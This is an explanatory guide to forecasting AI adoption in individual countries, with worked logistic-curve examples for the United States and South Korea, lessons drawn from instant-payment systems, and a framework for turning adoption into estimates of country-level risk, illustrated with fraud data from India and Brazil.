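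People who know English can use AI in English when it works badly in their own language. Daepp and Slaughter found more English in chatbot conversations than you would expect from the number of English speakers, especially where AI handled the local language badly. A forecaster should therefore check how well current models work in a country's languages and how many people there know English.

South Korea had climbed from 25th to 12th place in Microsoft's ranking by the second quarter of 2026, according to อินโฟเควสท์. Microsoft's explanations are government policy, the craze for Ghibli-style AI images and better Korean in AI models. On questions from the Korean university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 100.

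Policy is the least convincing explanation for the early growth. The government set up its National AI Strategy Committee only in September 2025, and some of the policies Microsoft lists were still being planned late that year. The craze may have brought in many users in April 2025, but it can hardly explain why use was still rising by 3.5 points a quarter a year later. The improvement in AI's Korean fits the timing best. It also resembles the small improvement that ends lock-in in Han and Wang's model.

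Japan's experience partly tests whether AI spreads faster once models handle the local language well. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, accuracy on a general knowledge test in Japanese rose from about 50% to 80%, and on a harder test GPT-5 scored slightly higher in Japanese (87%) than in English (85%). But in the second half of 2025, Japan's user share rose by only 2.4 percentage points, half as much as South Korea's, and growth picked up only in early 2026. Models' better language skills may have made rapid growth possible in both countries, but they did not determine its timing.

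Microsoft extends the language explanation to other Asian countries where AI use is growing fast, but the evidence there is weaker. The 14-language benchmark it cites omits the main languages of Thailand, Turkey, Laos and Mongolia, where AI use grew by more than 30%. The benchmark does include Swahili and Yoruba, but none of the fifteen economies where AI use grew fastest is in Africa.

### Is AI a "normal technology"?

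Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. After models improve, companies have to turn them into useful products, and people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them, which took about forty years. Regulation and the need for reliability add further delay where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

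Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that wide use can be shallow. They cite a 2024 estimate that about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but that it was involved in only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The 5.2% that Bick and colleagues found in early 2026 is above that range but still small.

An older example supports their argument. Silicon Continent describes a study of nearly all American police departments between 1987 and 2003. Clearance rates rose by 3.2 percentage points in departments that combined new computers with CompStat, a system that maps crimes and holds commanders responsible for them. Departments that bought the computers without changing how they worked saw no improvement.

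Others argue that sufficiently capable AI would avoid these delays. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted a "drop-in remote worker" that companies could use without first rebuilding their systems. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in December 2025 that if AI could do a good employee's work, companies would adopt it faster than they hire people, because it could read all their documents within minutes. On this view, adoption is slow mainly because AI is not yet good enough.

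In the insurer example, an agent that could learn the existing claims process by itself might cut the cost of a rebuild from $5 million to $1 million. The insurer would then need to save only $50,000 a year to justify the rebuild, and even the further $170,000 would be more than enough. Cheaper AI would also increase the saving.

Data on European firms partly support both sides. The share of EU firms using AI stayed at about 8% from 2021 to 2023, then rose to 14% in 2024 and 20% in 2025, which suggests that better AI removed part of the delay. Eurostat also added a technology to its list in 2025, which may explain some of that year's rise. Meanwhile, the standard deviation between countries grew from 4.9 to 10.0 percentage points, but it fell slightly as a fraction of the average, from about 0.6 to 0.5.

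The worker surveys support Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Between mid-2025 and early 2026, use at work rose by 3.6 points in the United States but only 0.1 to 1.1 points in Germany, France and Italy, where people could buy the same products at similar prices. If AI's abilities were the only limit, use should have risen in all four countries. The evidence is modest, though, because the difference between two countries' changes has a standard error of about 1.5 points from sampling alone.

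Evidence from software development supports the other side. The use of agents on GitHub has multiplied within months. Programmers already work with digital files, can test the results easily and need no licence.

How long adoption is delayed depends on what causes the delay in each kind of work. A better agent can make sense of a messy process without help, but it cannot grant itself access to patient records or take legal responsibility for a mistake. Delays should therefore be short where one company can let an agent work and easily check the results, and long where other people have to consent. The worker surveys ended in February 2026, and agents have improved a great deal since, so adoption may now depend less on employers than the surveys suggest. A good test will be whether French and Italian workers catch up even if their employers still do little to encourage them.

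### Which causes carry over from payments

Employer encouragement and language have no close counterpart in payments, so a forecaster has to add them to the causes in this table.

| Cause in payments | Does it carry over to AI? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination problem, for individual use | Not at all | A chatbot is useful even if nobody else has one. |
| Coordination problem, for work shared between organisations | Strongly | Every organisation involved has to accept the change, though agents that use ordinary websites may avoid part of the problem. There is little direct evidence yet. |
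| Lock-in, where AI is a feature of existing software | Weakly | The feature costs little to start using and replaces very little. |
| Lock-in, where AI replaces a whole process | Strongly | Rebuilding is expensive, and the existing process often works well enough. Better agents could change this quickly. |
| Leapfrogging | Weakly | AI at work depends on computers and digital records, which poorer countries have fewer of. Schoolwork is a possible exception. |
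| Low fees and easy enrolment | Weakly | Free chatbots are widely available, so fees explain little. The cost of devices and internet access still matters in poor countries. |
| Compulsory membership | Not at all | Individual users do not need a network that includes everyone. |
| Regulators' vetoes, for chatbots | Weakly | People can usually switch to another product, as they did in China. |
| Regulators' vetoes, for licensed professions | Strongly | The law reserves certain tasks for licensed people, though they can often use AI themselves. |
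| Resistance from incumbent firms | Weakly | Many large software companies sell AI themselves, but owners of websites and platforms can shut out rivals' agents. |
| Temporary pushes | Weakly | A craze can bring in users who stay, but they stay because they have learned what AI can do. |

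## Build the forecast for a country, with a worked example

A forecast of AI use in one country takes five steps.

1. Take a starting estimate from a reference class, a set of similar past cases.
2. Fit a curve to the country's own figures.
3. Adjust for causes that are likely to become stronger or weaker.
4. Give a range, and use past figures to check that it is wide enough.
5. Name the events that would break the curve, and give each a probability.

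This example forecasts the share of people who use AI in the United States and South Korea for the second quarter of 2027 and the last quarter of 2028.

### Start, speed and ceiling

Griliches's hybrid corn study shows why it helps to estimate the logistic curve's start, speed and ceiling separately. He defined the start as the date when farmers in a state planted hybrid seed on 10% of their corn land. That date depended mainly on seed companies, which had to breed a hybrid for local conditions and went first to the most profitable markets. The speed and ceiling depended more on how much farmers gained by switching.

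For generative AI the start was almost the same everywhere, so a forecaster has to estimate the speed and the ceiling. Rearranging the logistic formula makes this easier:

*ln(Y / (c − Y)) = a + bt*

If the ceiling *c* is right, the left-hand side plotted against time is a straight line whose slope is the speed *b*. The share rises by at most *bc/4* a year, which is 10 percentage points for a speed of 0.4 and a ceiling of 100%.

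Griliches estimated the ceilings by trying different values on graph paper until the points fell roughly on a line. In some states, adoption later rose well above his estimate.

Different processes can produce the same adoption curve, as Comin and Mestieri explain in *Technology Diffusion* (2013). In epidemic models, people adopt a technology when they hear about it from its users. In probit models, everyone knows about it, but each person waits until it is good or cheap enough to be worthwhile, as in Han and Wang's model of phone payments. If AI stopped improving, use would keep growing in an epidemic model, because users would still be telling others, but it would soon level off in a probit model.

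The Bass model, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969, separates people who adopt on their own from those who follow others:

*growth per year = (p + qY/c) × (c − Y)*

Here *p* is the strength of independent adoption and *q* the strength of imitation. If *p* is zero, this is the logistic curve with speed *q*. The Bass model is useful for a product that has just launched and has no users to imitate. But four figures per country are too few to reliably separate *p* from *q* for AI, so the logistic is enough here.

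### A starting estimate from past cases

The payment services in earlier sections can serve as a first reference class. The table gives the speed of each, assuming a ceiling of 100%.

| Service | Share of people using it | Speed per year |
|---|---|---|
| CoDi (Mexico) | Stayed at 2–3% | About 0 |
| Apple Pay (United States) | 13.2% in 2021, 25.7% in 2025 | 0.21 |
| Pix (Brazil) | 46% in 2021, 76.4% in 2024 | 0.45 |
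| SINPE Móvil (Costa Rica) | 52% at the end of 2022, 76% in mid-2024 | 0.72 |

The median speed in the class is 0.33. At that speed, the American share would rise from 33.0% in the second quarter of 2026 to 41% a year later. The class is small, and three of its four members were studied because they succeeded. It mainly shows that a forecast with a speed above 0.7 needs a good explanation.

South Korea has a closer reference class, because seven countries were near its present level in late 2025. According to Microsoft, 38% to 45% of working-age people in Ireland, France, Spain, New Zealand, Britain, the Netherlands and Qatar used AI at that time. By the second quarter of 2026, those shares had risen by 3.3 points (Spain) to 5.6 points (France), based on figures from อินโฟเควสท์. At the same pace, South Korea's share would rise from 40.6% to between 46% and 50% by the second quarter of 2027.

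### Fitting the curve

The American share rose from 28.3% in the second half of 2025 to 33.0% in the second quarter of 2026, and the South Korean share rose from 30.7% to 40.6%. The midpoints of these periods are 7.5 months (0.625 years) apart.

With a ceiling of 100%, the calculation for the United States is as follows:

1. For 28.3%, the left-hand side of the formula is *ln(28.3/71.7)*, or −0.930. For 33.0%, it is *ln(33.0/67.0)*, or −0.708.
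2. The difference is 0.221. Dividing it by 0.625 gives a speed of 0.354 a year.
3. Adding one year's growth to −0.708 gives −0.354.
4. Converting back, *100 / (1 + e^0.354)* is 41.2%.

The same steps with other ceilings and dates give this table.

| Country and ceiling | Speed per year | Second quarter of 2027 | Last quarter of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 100% | 0.35 | 41% | 54% |
| United States, 80% | 0.40 | 41% | 52% |
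| United States, 60% | 0.50 | 40% | 49% |
| South Korea, 100% | 0.69 | 58% | 79% |
| South Korea, 80% | 0.81 | 56% | 71% |
| South Korea, 60% | 1.11 | 52% | 58% |

Lowering the ceiling from 100% to 60% changes the United States forecast by about one point for 2027 and nearly six for 2028. By the end of 2030, the forecast would be 71% with the higher ceiling and 55% with the lower one. The ceiling matters sooner for South Korea because its share is already two-thirds of the way to 60%.

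The forecast also depends on how the figures are dated. 조 (2026), in *MS “韓 생성형 AI 사용률 40% 첫 돌파…세계 12위로 상승”*, dates the 40.6% to June, and Microsoft dates some of its late-2025 figures to the end of the year. If the two figures are only six months apart, the same growth took less time, and the forecasts for the United States rise to 43% and 60% with a ceiling of 100%, and to 42% and 51% with a ceiling of 60%. Midpoints are the better choice because each figure covers a whole period, but the choice of dates affects the 2028 forecast about as much as the ceiling does.

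#### The data cannot yet choose a ceiling

Griliches tested for a straight line, which means a constant speed. The next table applies his test to all four figures for each country.

| Country and ceiling | First to second half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 to first quarter of 2026 | First to second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 100% | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| United States, 60% | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
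| South Korea, 100% | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| South Korea, 60% | 0.64 | 1.16 | 1.02 |

With either ceiling, growth in both countries sped up in early 2026 and then slowed a little. Neither ceiling produces a straight line, so we need other evidence to choose one. The UAE and Singapore have already passed 60%, so 60% is not a general limit for AI adoption. But both are small, rich states with unusually active AI policies, so a lower limit may still apply elsewhere. A ceiling of 80% is a reasonable middle value for this example.

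### Adjust only for what is likely to change

A country's growth rate already reflects everything that has been speeding up or slowing down adoption there. For example, American employers encourage AI use more than European ones do, but the recent American figures already include the effect, so raising the forecast because of it would count it twice. Encouragement is a reason to adjust the forecast only if it is likely to grow faster or more slowly than it has so far.

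If a country has no figures of its own, the forecaster starts from other countries' levels and adjusts for lasting differences. A plausible difference may still predict little. Microsoft links high AI use in the UAE to public trust in AI, which is about 67% there and 32% in the United States. But it also reports that Western European countries average the same level of trust as the United States, and several of them have much higher AI use than the United States does.

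AI models' improving Korean has helped adoption grow in South Korea, but further improvement will probably bring in fewer new users, because OpenAI's models already get full marks on the Korean university entrance exam. Growth also slowed in the latest quarter. Using that quarter's speed with a ceiling of 80% lowers the forecast for 2027 from 56% to 54%.

The forecast based on the seven similar countries is about 48%. AI adoption has grown faster in South Korea than in those countries for a year, so South Korea's own trend deserves more weight. Weighting the trend two-thirds and the similar countries one-third gives 52%. The same method gives 66% for the last quarter of 2028.

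For the United States, the payment services and the fitted curve both give about 41%, and there is no strong reason to adjust that figure. Growth slowed slightly in the last quarter, but Apple's new assistant may bring in people who have never opened a chatbot. Those users would raise the forecast only if Microsoft counts the assistant among the services it tracks.

### How wide the range should be

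A forecaster can estimate the likely error by fitting a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% to the two figures for 2025, projecting it to the second quarter of 2026, and comparing the result with the actual figure.

| Country | Forecast | Actual | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 69.4% | 73.3% | −3.9 |
| South Korea | 37.3% | 40.6% | −3.3 |
| Japan | 22.5% | 24.7% | −2.2 |
| United States | 30.9% | 33.0% | −2.1 |
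| France | 47.9% | 49.6% | −1.7 |
| New Zealand | 44.2% | 44.1% | +0.1 |

Across the ten countries with the highest use in late 2025, plus the United States, South Korea and Japan, the forecast was off by an average of 1.7 points. Assuming no growth would have been off by 5.3 points, and a straight line through the two 2025 figures by 1.8, so the S-curve adds almost no accuracy over a few months.

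The forecasts were too low in 12 of the 13 countries, probably because something common to all of them, such as better models or a change in Microsoft's data, raised measured growth. The 13 errors are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to 13, and anyone forecasting use in many countries should expect to be too high or too low in most of them at once.

One way to turn this into a range is to assume that the speed of growth could change again by as much as it did after 2025. For the low end, the speed falls back to its 2025 value and the ceiling is 60%. For the high end, the speed rises by the same amount and the ceiling is 100%. This gives 48–63% for South Korea in 2027, though the slowest of the similar countries is a reason to lower the bottom to 46%.

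| Forecast of AI user share | Central estimate | 80% range if no event breaks the curve |
|---|---|---|
| United States, second quarter of 2027 | 41% | 37–45% |
| United States, last quarter of 2028 | 52% | 42–64% |
| South Korea, second quarter of 2027 | 52% | 46–63% |
| South Korea, last quarter of 2028 | 66% | 55–87% |

The 80% is a judgement, since one surprise is too little data to calculate it.

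### Jumps and stalls

In 2019, a forecaster using a smooth curve would not have predicted the sudden rise of SINPE Móvil in Costa Rica. Individual use of AI probably has no such tipping point, but mandates, crazes and AI products preinstalled on phones can still cause jumps. AI use could have a tipping point in work that several organisations share.

If a mandate covers a share *m* of the population, and a share *u* of those people already use AI, the adoption rate can jump by at most *m(1 − u)*. Suppose South Korean schools and public agencies required 4 million working-age people to use an AI assistant, and 60% of them already did. The mandate would add up to 1.6 million users, or 4.4% of the country's 36 million working-age people. That is more than the growth in the latest quarter.

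A stall is harder to recognise, because growth often slows and then resumes. Norway's share rose only from 45.3% to 46.4% in the second half of 2025, which looked like a ceiling, but it had reached 49.4% by the second quarter of 2026.

For South Korea, a forecaster might give a 10% chance to a stall that leaves the share below 43% in the second quarter of 2027, and a 10% chance to a jump that takes it above 60%. Nobody has the data to calculate these probabilities. If the share has about a two-thirds chance of passing 50% when neither happens, the overall chance is *0.8 × 2/3 + 0.1*, or about 63%.

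Some events should change these forecasts when they happen, and others should not.

- South Korea's figure for the last quarter of 2026 will be the first useful evidence about its ceiling. The fitted curves give 49% with a ceiling of 100% and 47% with a ceiling of 60%. For the United States, the two curves will not be two points apart until late 2027.
- A long ban on a leading chatbot would lower the forecast if people had no good substitute. A four-week ban like Italy's would hardly affect a measure that counts anyone who visits an AI service once in a quarter.
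- If a government or a large employer announces a mandate, the formula above gives its maximum effect. The forecaster should add that only when people have to comply, as Mexican banks supported CoDi without getting their customers to use it.
- If Microsoft adds a popular service to its list, the forecaster should start again from the new figures.

### How published forecasts treat countries

Most well-known AI forecasts cover the world, the United States, or the companies that build the models. They can still help with a country forecast if the forecaster knows which assumptions about adoption they use.

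#### Economic models with a single adoption rate

*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Daron Acemoglu, 2024) estimates that about 20% of tasks in the American economy are exposed to AI and that companies could profitably automate about 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. For another country, both numbers would change. Where wages are lower, automating a task saves less money, so fewer tasks would be worth automating.

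Using a single adoption rate for every country would have produced bad forecasts for payments in Latin America. A forecaster who relied on Brazil's experience with Pix would have wrongly predicted that nearly half of Mexico's population would be using CoDi within months.

#### Scenarios about the leading developers

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, follows a fictional American AI company and its Chinese rival month by month. It is about how quickly AI improves and what the two governments do, so AI use in Kenya or France hardly matters to the story. That focus suits its subject, but it would be a mistake to read the scenario as a forecast for other countries. A similar story about payments, written in 2007, would have followed the American card networks and perhaps Alipay in China, and left out M-Pesa in Kenya.

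The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), reports that over half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Its outlook to 2030 describes three paths for AI capabilities. Progress could level off, continue at its recent pace, or speed up dramatically if AI starts to accelerate AI research. A forecaster can use these paths to set a low, middle and high ceiling for a country's adoption, because more people will find AI worth using if it is more capable.

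*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises another group of scenarios, in which humans gradually lose control to AI. Its main targets, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extrapolate current trends and include feedback that makes the risks worse, but none that slows them down. Jedlička argues that they leave out lock-in, organised opposition and the different speeds at which AI spreads under different political systems. The history of payments supports this criticism, since banks, regulators and satisfied card users all slowed adoption for years. But the argument is conceptual, so a forecaster still has to estimate how much each factor would slow AI in a given country.

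#### Readiness indices

The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index scores countries on digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. It places Denmark and the United States near the top, well above the UAE. In early 2026, however, Microsoft estimated that 31.2% of working-age people used AI in Denmark and 31.3% in the United States, compared with 70.1% in the UAE.

An index like this measures conditions that make AI useful, and it may predict later productivity better than current use. It leaves out how much AI improves on what people already have. An index of readiness for mobile money based on income and bank branches would have ranked South Africa well above Kenya, even though M-Pesa succeeded in Kenya and failed in South Africa.

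### Common errors

Forecasters can easily make the mistake of applying the leader's path to other countries. With South Korea's speed of 0.69, the United States would reach nearly 50% in the second quarter of 2027, about 8 percentage points more than on its own trend. Assuming that a country will stay a fixed number of years behind another is no safer. Comin and Mestieri measure such gaps with a usage lag, the number of years since the United States last had another country's current level of use. Uruguay produced as much electricity per head in 1990 as the United States had in 1949, a lag of 41 years.

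Japan is more than a year behind the United States in AI adoption, because the US rate had already passed Japan's current 24.7% by early 2025. If that lag stayed the same, Japan would reach at most about 32% in the second quarter of 2027, while extending Japan's own trend gives 36%.

Forecasters also tend to rely too much on income. South Korea and Japan have similar incomes per head, but AI use is far higher in South Korea. Income is more useful for judging what might hold a country back, such as the cost of devices, than for directly predicting the share of people who use AI.

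Access to AI limits a country's adoption ceiling, though not everyone with access uses it. Only about two-thirds of people in the Global South are online. If all of them used AI at the same rate as the UAE's whole working-age population, about 48% of people in the Global South would use it. A forecaster who sets a ceiling of 80% for a typical country in the South is therefore also forecasting much wider internet access, and should say so.

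A ceiling that a computer estimates from early data is unreliable. If a country's user share is 10% in the first year and 12% in the second, three almost identical figures for the third year lead to very different ceilings.

| Share in the third year | Ceiling of the fitted logistic |
|---|---|
| 14.2% | 38% |
| 14.3% | 67% |
| 14.4% | None (growth looks exponential) |

National estimates of AI use have errors much larger than a tenth of a percentage point, so the fitted ceiling would be mostly noise. Until growth has clearly slowed, it is better to try several ceilings and show how the forecast changes.

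Perhaps the most serious error is to treat AI as a fixed product. A better version could end a long pause in growth, as with phone payments. It is also a mistake to assume that every improvement brings in new users. Better scores in advanced mathematics matter little to someone who wants help with a tax form in Yoruba.

### Scoring the forecast later

Scoring starts with saving the forecast, the reasons for it and a copy of the data on the day it is made, as a record of what the forecaster knew. Microsoft publishes its country figures as a data file, which makes them easy to save. Our World in Data republishes the series, but the newest figures in its April 2026 version were for the second half of 2025, so it may be too slow to settle a question on time. Newspapers can help confirm which figure is the latest. For example, Nam (2026), in *[Graphic News] S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption*,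 was still reporting South Korea's second-quarter share in the middle of November.

The simplest way to score a central estimate is by its distance from the published figure. That distance alone is a poor measure of skill, so the forecaster should compare it with the errors of two simple forecasts, one that assumes no change and one that continues the past trend in a straight line. Getting within 2 points is impressive if the straight line missed by 6, but not if it missed by 1.

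A range needs a score that rewards both accuracy and precision. The interval score does this, and lower is better:

*score = width + (2/α) × distance outside the range*

For an 80% range, *α* is 0.2, so each percentage point by which the result falls outside the range adds a penalty of 10. Suppose one forecaster gives 37–45% for the United States and another gives 30–55%. If the result is 42%, the first scores 8 and the second 25. If it is 47%, the first scores *8 + 10 × 2*, or 28, and the second still scores 25. The narrower range is better only if the forecaster has good reason to be that confident.

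For yes-or-no questions, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The 63% forecast that South Korea passes 50% would score 0.14 if it does and 0.40 if it doesn't. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. The score on one question is almost no evidence of a forecaster's skill, because a 63% forecast should turn out wrong more than a third of the time.

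Adding more countries helps less than it seems to, because the forecast errors often go in the same direction. A forecaster can partly correct for this by also scoring the predicted differences between countries. For instance, predicting that South Korea will be 11 points ahead of the United States tests what the forecaster knows about those two countries, even if AI improves faster than expected everywhere.

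When a forecast misses, the forecaster should work out which part was wrong, because each error calls for a different change to the next forecast. If the American share reaches 48% in 2027 after steady growth, the forecast speed was too low. If it reaches 48% because phones started to come with an assistant that Microsoft counts, the speed may have been right and the probability of a jump too low. If South Korea levels off at 55%, the ceiling was too high.

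## Turn an adoption forecast into a judgement about risk in one country

A forecast that 52% of working-age South Koreans will use AI in mid-2027 is of little use on its own to an official deciding what harm to prepare for. Some harm grows with the country's own use of AI, some would arrive even if nobody there used it, and some comes from adopting it too slowly. Jurisdiction-specific risk is the part of a technology's risk that depends on a country's own rules, defences and level of use.

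### How adoption changes risk

A country's risk from its own use of AI grows as its people and organisations do more with it. If a benefits office uses AI to decide a million claims rather than a thousand, it will make more mistakes even if the AI is just as accurate. The country also comes to depend on the companies that supply its AI, and more jobs change or disappear. The share of companies that use AI in production is a better guide to the effect on jobs than the share of people who have opened a chatbot.

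Risk from outside a country depends on what AI can do anywhere in the world, so slow adoption at home does not protect against it. Bengio and colleagues report that, according to AI companies' own security analyses, criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks. An attacker abroad only needs a way into a hospital's network, whether or not the hospital's staff use AI. Maragno and Yamazato, in *O estado de fraude e do estelionato digital no Brasil*, describe a multinational that lost about R$129 million after an employee joined a video call in which all the other participants were AI-generated.

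Delay creates risk when attackers adopt AI before defenders do. If criminals use AI to find flaws in software and a city's IT department does not, the city is worse off than if both used it. A central body can shorten the delay by equipping every defender. The company that runs UPI, India's instant payment system, gives all banks an AI system that flags and declines suspicious payments, according to *Rise in Cybercrimes and Fraud linked to UPI* (Ministry of Finance, 2025).

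The same harm can arise in more than one way. A call centre in Manila can lose work because its American clients adopt AI, even if few people in the Philippines use it.

### A formula for expected harm

*expected harm = exposure × chance of harm per use × share not prevented*

Exposure is the number of times a year that people use the technology in a way that could cause the harm. The chance of harm per use is what it would be without safeguards, and the last term is the share of harmful cases that safeguards fail to stop. The result is the number of harmful events a year. Multiplying it by the average cost of an event gives the yearly cost.

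The numbers in this example are invented. Two countries each have 10 million working-age people. In the fast adopter, 60% of them use AI to fill in official forms, 100 times a year each. In the slow adopter, 20% do so, 50 times a year each. Without checks, one use in 10,000 would lead to a serious mistake, such as a lost benefit payment. The fast adopter has had more time to build checks, so it catches 80% of these mistakes, compared with 50% in the slow adopter.

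| Invented example | Fast adopter | Slow adopter |
|---|---|---|
| Uses per year | 600 million | 100 million |
| Serious mistakes without checks | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| Share not prevented | 20% | 50% |
| Mistakes that cause harm | 12,000 | 5,000 |
| Harmful mistakes per million uses | 20 | 50 |

The fast adopter has 2.4 times as many harmful mistakes as the slow adopter, even though each use is 60% less likely to end in one. Its checks would have to catch about 92% of mistakes to bring the total down to the slow adopter's level. Its exposure is six times as high because its user share is three times as high and each user does twice as much. A risk assessment therefore needs to forecast depth of use as well as user share.

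For cyberattacks, exposure is the number of attacks, which need not depend on how much the country uses AI. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that foreign attackers make 2,000 serious AI-assisted attempts a year against each country, and that 5% of them, or 100, would cause harm if nobody defended against them. Defenders who use AI fail to stop 30% of those 100, and defenders without it fail to stop 60%. The fast adopter then suffers 30 harmful attacks a year and the slow adopter 60. If the slow adopter's defenders catch up after 18 months, the delay will have led to 45 extra harmful attacks. The fast adopter could lose this advantage by giving AI agents access to sensitive systems, because each agent gives attackers another possible way in.

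The formula gives an average, so it doesn't show whether harm is spread out or comes all at once. Suppose ten public agencies each have a 1% chance of losing their AI on any given day. On average, 0.1 agencies lose it per day, whether they share one supplier or each have their own. But with a shared supplier, all ten lose their AI together on one day in a hundred, which would practically never happen with ten suppliers that fail independently.

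### Did fast adopters suffer more fraud per payment?

Readers can compare India's fraud figures with the number and value of UPI payments reported in Outlook Money's *UPI Transaction Value Reaches Rs 314 Lakh Crore In FY26* (2026).

| Financial year | UPI payments | Reported frauds | Frauds per million payments | Loss per ₹100,000 paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 46.0 billion | 407,000 | 8.9 | ₹2.9 |
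| 2022–23 | 83.7 billion | 725,000 | 8.7 | ₹4.1 |
| 2023–24 | 131.1 billion | 1,342,000 | 10.2 | ₹5.4 |
| 2024–25 | 185.9 billion | 1,264,000 | 6.8 | ₹3.8 |

Over these three years, payments quadrupled and reported frauds tripled, so a payment became about 23% less likely to be fraudulent. But the share of money lost to fraud rose by 31%, because the average fraud grew from about ₹5,900 to ₹7,800 while the average payment shrank from about ₹1,830 to ₹1,400. Payments shrank as Indians began using UPI for smaller purchases.

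Both rates peaked in 2023–24 and then fell while use kept growing. We would expect this if safeguards were catching up, but a change in reporting can produce the same pattern. In a separate Indian series on digital payment fraud, cases fell from 293,239 in 2023–24 to 5,997 in 2025–26. The government warned that banks had changed how they report fraud, according to Kashmir Life's *Digital Payment Frauds Touch Rs 4,457 Cr In 11 Years, Govt Says*.

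Fraud on Pix in Brazil cost R$4.94 billion in 2024, 70% more than the year before, according to central bank figures in Tribuna de Minas. The value of Pix payments grew 54%, from R$17.1 trillion to R$26.4 trillion, according to Banco Central do Brasil's *Relatório de Gestão do Pix 2023-2025* (2026). Losses per R$100,000 sent therefore rose only from about R$17 to R$19. Growth in use accounts for roughly four-fifths of the increase in losses.

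These numbers are rough. Tribuna de Minas also reports a different total for 2024, R$6.5 billion, 80% more than in 2023, which would mean the loss rate rose by about 17% rather than 10%. Many victims never report the fraud. In a survey quoted in an anti-fraud plan by Brazil's banks and the Ministério da Justiça e Segurança Pública (2025), the most common reason for not reporting, given by 65%, was that they didn't think anything could be done. If it becomes easier to get money back, reported fraud could rise even while actual fraud falls.

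Total fraud clearly rose in fast-adopting countries as use grew, but the evidence on the fraud rate is mixed. Brazil and India both adopted quickly, yet Brazil lost about five times as much to fraud per unit of money sent. Some of that difference may come from what each country counts as fraud, but the difference is still a reason not to infer a fraud rate from the speed of adoption.

Countries that adopt a technology slowly are a poor guide to its risks in countries that adopt it quickly. American Banker's *Brazilian heist highlights real-time payment fraud concerns* reports that there had been minimal fraud on instant payment systems in the United States. But few Americans use those systems, so we would expect a low total even if each payment were as risky as one in Brazil.

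Some of the fraud on a new system also replaces other crime. Maragno and Yamazato, who manage fraud prevention at Banco do Brasil, argue that Brazilian criminals have moved from street robbery to digital fraud. If so, the net harm from Pix is smaller than its fraud losses. Similarly, a risk assessment for AI has to subtract the harm from the mistakes that officials and clerks would have made in the work AI takes over.

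Fraud has not driven Brazilians away from Pix. The head of the central bank reported that about 86% of adults use it and 80% trust it, slightly more than trust the Catholic Church (Galípolo, 2026). A government therefore can't count on people abandoning a risky technology before the harm becomes large.

### When many institutions depend on one supplier

At 2 a.m. on 30 June 2025, thieves began emptying an account that BMP, a Brazilian financial institution, held at the central bank to settle payments. They got in through C&M Software, which connects smaller institutions to Brazil's payment system. According to a timeline from LACNIC (2025), which manages internet addresses in Latin America, BMP found out two hours later, when an executive at another bank reported receiving a Pix payment of R$18 million. BMP took another three hours to stop the transfers.

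The thieves took money from at least six institutions. Estimates of the total range from R$400 million to R$3 billion, and LACNIC cites a preliminary central bank figure of R$800 million. The attack may have cost little to carry out, since a C&M worker confessed to selling a login and password for R$15,000, according to Pati and Hessel (2025).

The central bank disconnected C&M as a precaution. LACNIC reports that several institutions relying on the company could not process payments between 30 June and 3 July, so customers lost service as well. The central bank says its own systems have never been successfully attacked, but that did little to help institutions that connected to those systems only through C&M.

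A list of Brazil's banks would not have revealed this weakness, because the six institutions looked independent. Dependence on AI can be hidden in the same way. A hospital, a court and a tax office may buy software from three companies that all rely on one AI model or on one company's data centres. To find such weak points, an official has to ask each supplier which other companies it depends on.

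Dependence is easier to see in Kenya, where M-Pesa has long had around 90% or more of all mobile money accounts. In April 2017, a fault in Safaricom's network left customers unable to use M-Pesa for hours. M-Pesa's trust accounts protect customers' money if Safaricom goes bankrupt, but they don't help someone who has to pay a bus fare during an outage. Kenyans could still use cash, but the same fault would have done more harm in a country where hardly anyone carried it.

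For AI, the equivalent of cash is staff who can still do the work. One person can switch chatbots within minutes, but a benefits office that has dismissed its caseworkers can't replace them in a week, and may also have to test every form and procedure again before using another company's model. A slow adopter is less exposed to this harm because it can still work the old way.

### Safeguards that came after the harm

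Brazil's central bank has added safeguards to Pix throughout its life, but several important ones came only after the system had grown very large.

| Date | Safeguard | Time since launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | The recipient's bank may hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours, and victims can ask for a refund | About 1 year |
| November 2024 | A device that the customer has not registered can send at most R$200 per payment and R$1,000 a day | 4 years |
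| September 2025 | Payments from institutions that connect through a technology supplier, or lack central bank authorisation, may not exceed R$15,000 | Nearly 5 years |
| October 2025 | Victims can dispute a payment directly in their bank's app | Nearly 5 years |
| May 2026 | The refund system traces money through several accounts | 5½ years |

The R$15,000 limit came about two months after the C&M theft. With the limit, thieves would need 1,200 payments to move the R$18 million that alerted BMP, so banks would have more chances to notice. The limit has little effect on ordinary users, since 71% of Pix payments in 2025 were for R$100 or less.

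Maragno and Yamazato write that the refund system at first returned only about 8% of the money victims disputed. Banks could freeze only the first account that received the money, and criminals quickly moved it on through accounts they had rented or opened with stolen documents. The version that follows the money beyond the first account has been running since 11 May 2026, according to Jornal de Brasília's *BC esclarece informação sobre Mecanismo Especial de Devolução 2 0* (2026).

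Criminals also exploited the refund system by obtaining refunds they had no right to, in a scheme that made merchants lose money twice. The central bank responded by giving merchants 80 days rather than 30 to dispute such a refund (Diario de Pernambuco, *Como é a nova regra do Pix*, 2026). A safeguard can therefore become less effective as criminals adapt, so an assessment should not assume that it will keep preventing the same share of fraud.

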